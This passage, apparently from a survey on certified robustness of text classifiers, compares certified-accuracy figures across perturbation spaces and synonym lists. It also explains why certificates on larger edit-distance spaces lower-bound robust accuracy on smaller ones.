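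The choice of space can change the percentage even when the network stays the same. In the ARC experiments, the ordinarily trained LSTM's exhaustive accuracy was almost 14 points lower when duplications replaced deletions. Different synonym lists can have a similar effect. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews with their convolutional network, while Ye and colleagues report 79.74% for the same method with a different synonym list and sample of reviews.

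If one perturbation space contains another, a certificate for the larger space also covers the smaller one. For the same classifier and texts, certified accuracy on the larger space is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy on the smaller one. The reverse does not hold, and the bound does not apply across different classifiers.

A larger radius is not always better either, because a larger edit-distance ball contains more texts whose correct label differs from the original text's. The problem is smaller for long texts, since changing one word rarely alters the correct label of a 230-word review. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance only approximates similarity of meaning.
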